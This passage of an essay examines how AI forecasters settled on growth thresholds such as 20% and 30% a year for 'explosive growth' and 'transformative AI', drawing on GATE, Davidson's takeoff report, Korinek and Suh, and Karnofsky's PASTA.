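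Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2001 paper by Hanson in which annual output growth rises from 4.3% before the widespread use of machine intelligence to about 40% afterwards. That is a factor of 9.3, close to the factor of 9 in Korinek and Suh, but only Hanson's economy passes 30%, because it starts from faster growth.

Korinek and Suh's future should count as transformative, since machines can do all human work in it and wages collapse before automation is complete. Under Karnofsky's 2016 definition, AI that could do most jobs at roughly the cost of human workers would qualify whatever the growth rate. Davidson was asking whether growth could be explosive, and he could reasonably answer that 18% is too slow for that term without denying that the world had changed. His threshold for explosive growth should not be treated as the definition of transformative AI.

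The 18% figure also depends on the model's assumptions. With the same preferences, growth would reach 30% a year if each dollar of capital produced about 66 cents instead of 50. The first version of the model also leaves out technological progress. When Korinek and Suh let machines automate research as well, growth could accelerate without limit. When they added a natural resource in fixed supply, the economy eventually stagnated. The 18% figure has nevertheless become the model's best-known result, and Korinek repeated it alongside the 2% baseline in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

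### The difference between 20% and 30% in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model of the world economy in which investment in computing power lets AI perform a growing share of human tasks. The extra output pays for more computing power, which allows further automation. GATE's treatment of automation draws partly on Cotra's 2020 report. In the model, growth during automation was 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, or about 6% to 60% a year. Epoch AI warned readers not to treat these results as precise predictions.

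Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, used the GATE model to ask how much automation explosive growth would require. They kept growth above 30% as the "strict bar". With the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks, but exceeding 30% requires AI that can do about 50–70% of them. Automating the additional 20–40% of tasks could take many years, depending on how hard they are, so anyone using GATE to estimate when AI will become transformative has to choose a threshold first.

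The model assumes that AI can fully replace people at every task without robots or other special equipment, which biases its growth rates upward. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also explains that the model leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which biases them downward. Potlogea and Ho reran the model with less favourable assumptions, in which investors were unsure how much AI could automate, developers captured only part of the value of their research, and workers who lost their tasks did not move to others. Growth was then 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. That is four times the present rate and similar to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century, but below all the thresholds in the table above. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

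The model's default settings gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. The IMF's October 2026 forecast for 2027 is 3.4%. So a model can be wrong by far more than the 10 percentage points between 20% and 30%, even when its builders base its settings on available data and expert opinion.

### From growth to abilities

Davidson used the 30% figure less when he turned from whether AI would accelerate growth to how suddenly it might do so. His 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* defines a transformative impact as a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, for example one in which growth becomes about ten times as fast. He does not convert the tenfold increase into a specific growth rate, and because it is only an example, other kinds of transition could also qualify.

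To measure the speed of the change, he chose the time it takes growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Growth of 5% is well above the recent 3%, so it would be a sign of something unusual unless the world was recovering from a war or disaster. At 20%, he expected people to be struggling to keep up. He called both points fairly arbitrary, and he did not base them on 1700 or 1850. By this measure, the change would be complete when world output was growing at less than seven times its present rate, well before a tenfold acceleration.

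Davidson also considered the ratio between successive doubling times of the world economy, a measure he took from Christiano. If the economy doubled in 24 years, then in 8 and then in 2, the ratios would be 3 and 4. Forecasters can compare these ratios with history without choosing a growth threshold. Davidson found that four doublings between 1100 and 1913 each took between a third and a half as long as the one before. But people find these ratios harder to picture than a growth rate.

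Davidson relied mainly on a measure of AI's abilities rather than growth, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by what people earned from doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably adapt its work to the AI within a year if it made this a priority. Davidson emphasised abilities for two reasons. Economic effects may appear only long after dangerous abilities do, a point Kokotajlo had also made. Output may also fail to reflect what AI can do, because no amount of thinking will build a house without materials and machines. In his model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold until technology improved or people built more physical capital.

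Karnofsky's definition had never included a growth rate, and in 2021 he narrowed it in another way. He introduced PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", to mean one or more AI systems that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. PASTA resembles the AI scientists in his 2016 definition, but it doesn't have to invent a technology that observers credit with transforming the world. A forecaster could in principle identify PASTA by testing what it can do.

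His stated reason was that he thought the term "artificial general intelligence" carried unnecessary baggage. He argued that AI could make this century the most important in history without having every human ability, because the supply of human minds limits progress and PASTA would remove that limit. He did not offer the new term as a correction to Cotra's growth threshold, but it avoids the choice of baseline and would cover AI that could transform research while governments kept it out of the rest of the economy.

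In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Hadshar reports that, in Cotra's new estimates of computing costs, AI chips had improved, large companies paid two to three times less for them than she had assumed, and developers were using a larger share of their capacity. These changes affect when someone can afford to train a given model, but they don't help decide whether the growth threshold should be 20% or 30%.

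*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the acceleration as a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This keeps the factor of ten but leaves out the growth rate it multiplies. Converting the claim into output growth requires choosing that rate. A century of 2% annual growth multiplies output by 7.2, and fitting that into ten years requires growth of 22% a year. A century of 3% growth multiplies it by 19, which would require 34%. However, technology and output need not advance together, and the paper's claim does not depend on either figure.

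### Recent use of growth rates

Most economists who forecast the effects of AI have predicted growth well below any of these thresholds. In a survey of European economists that Chow and colleagues cite, 64% expected AI to raise world growth to 4–6% a year over the next decade, though many of these added that they expected a smaller rise. The other 36% expected no change.

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025. Twelve put the extra growth from AI between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two are Korinek and Suh's 18% and Epoch AI's 30%. A threshold of 5%, 10% or 15% would therefore sort all the forecasts in the same way, and raising it to 30% would change only how Korinek and Suh's forecast is classified.

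Cunningham lists these last two figures as growth above the usual rate, but both are total rates. Korinek and Suh's 18% is 16 percentage points above growth in business as usual. A reader who added 18 points to present world growth of 3% would get 21% and wrongly conclude that the model passes Cotra's lower bound. Cunningham also quotes Erdil, who worked on GATE, the source of the 30% figure, as saying that he did not personally predict average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years.

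*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses 30% annual growth as a scenario. It takes the figure from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. The scenario starts from the world economy's historical trend of 2.07% a year, so growth would become more than fourteen times as fast. The paper treats 30% as a fixed figure, although the number began as ten times the present rate.

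Researchers also use "explosive growth" without any number. In economic theory, the term can mean that the growth rate keeps rising without limit, or that output becomes infinite at a finite date. An economy that grew by exactly 35% every year would be explosive in Davidson's sense but not in either of these. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes recent work by Davidson on the demanding conditions under which automating AI research would lead to explosive growth, and gives no rate in its summary.

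Among the works named here that set a numerical threshold, 30% is the most common figure. Erdil and Besiroglu, Chow and colleagues, and Potlogea and Ho all use it, while the Forecasting Research Institute uses 15% and Davidson ends his measure of takeoff at 20%. This group is too small to show what most researchers do, and its members did not work independently. Open Philanthropy supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review, and Davidson commented on it. He thanked Erdil, Besiroglu, Halperin, Korinek and Aschenbrenner for their comments on his takeoff report. The popularity of 30% is therefore evidence that Davidson's definition was convenient and widely read among people who knew each other's work, but it does not strengthen the historical case for the number.
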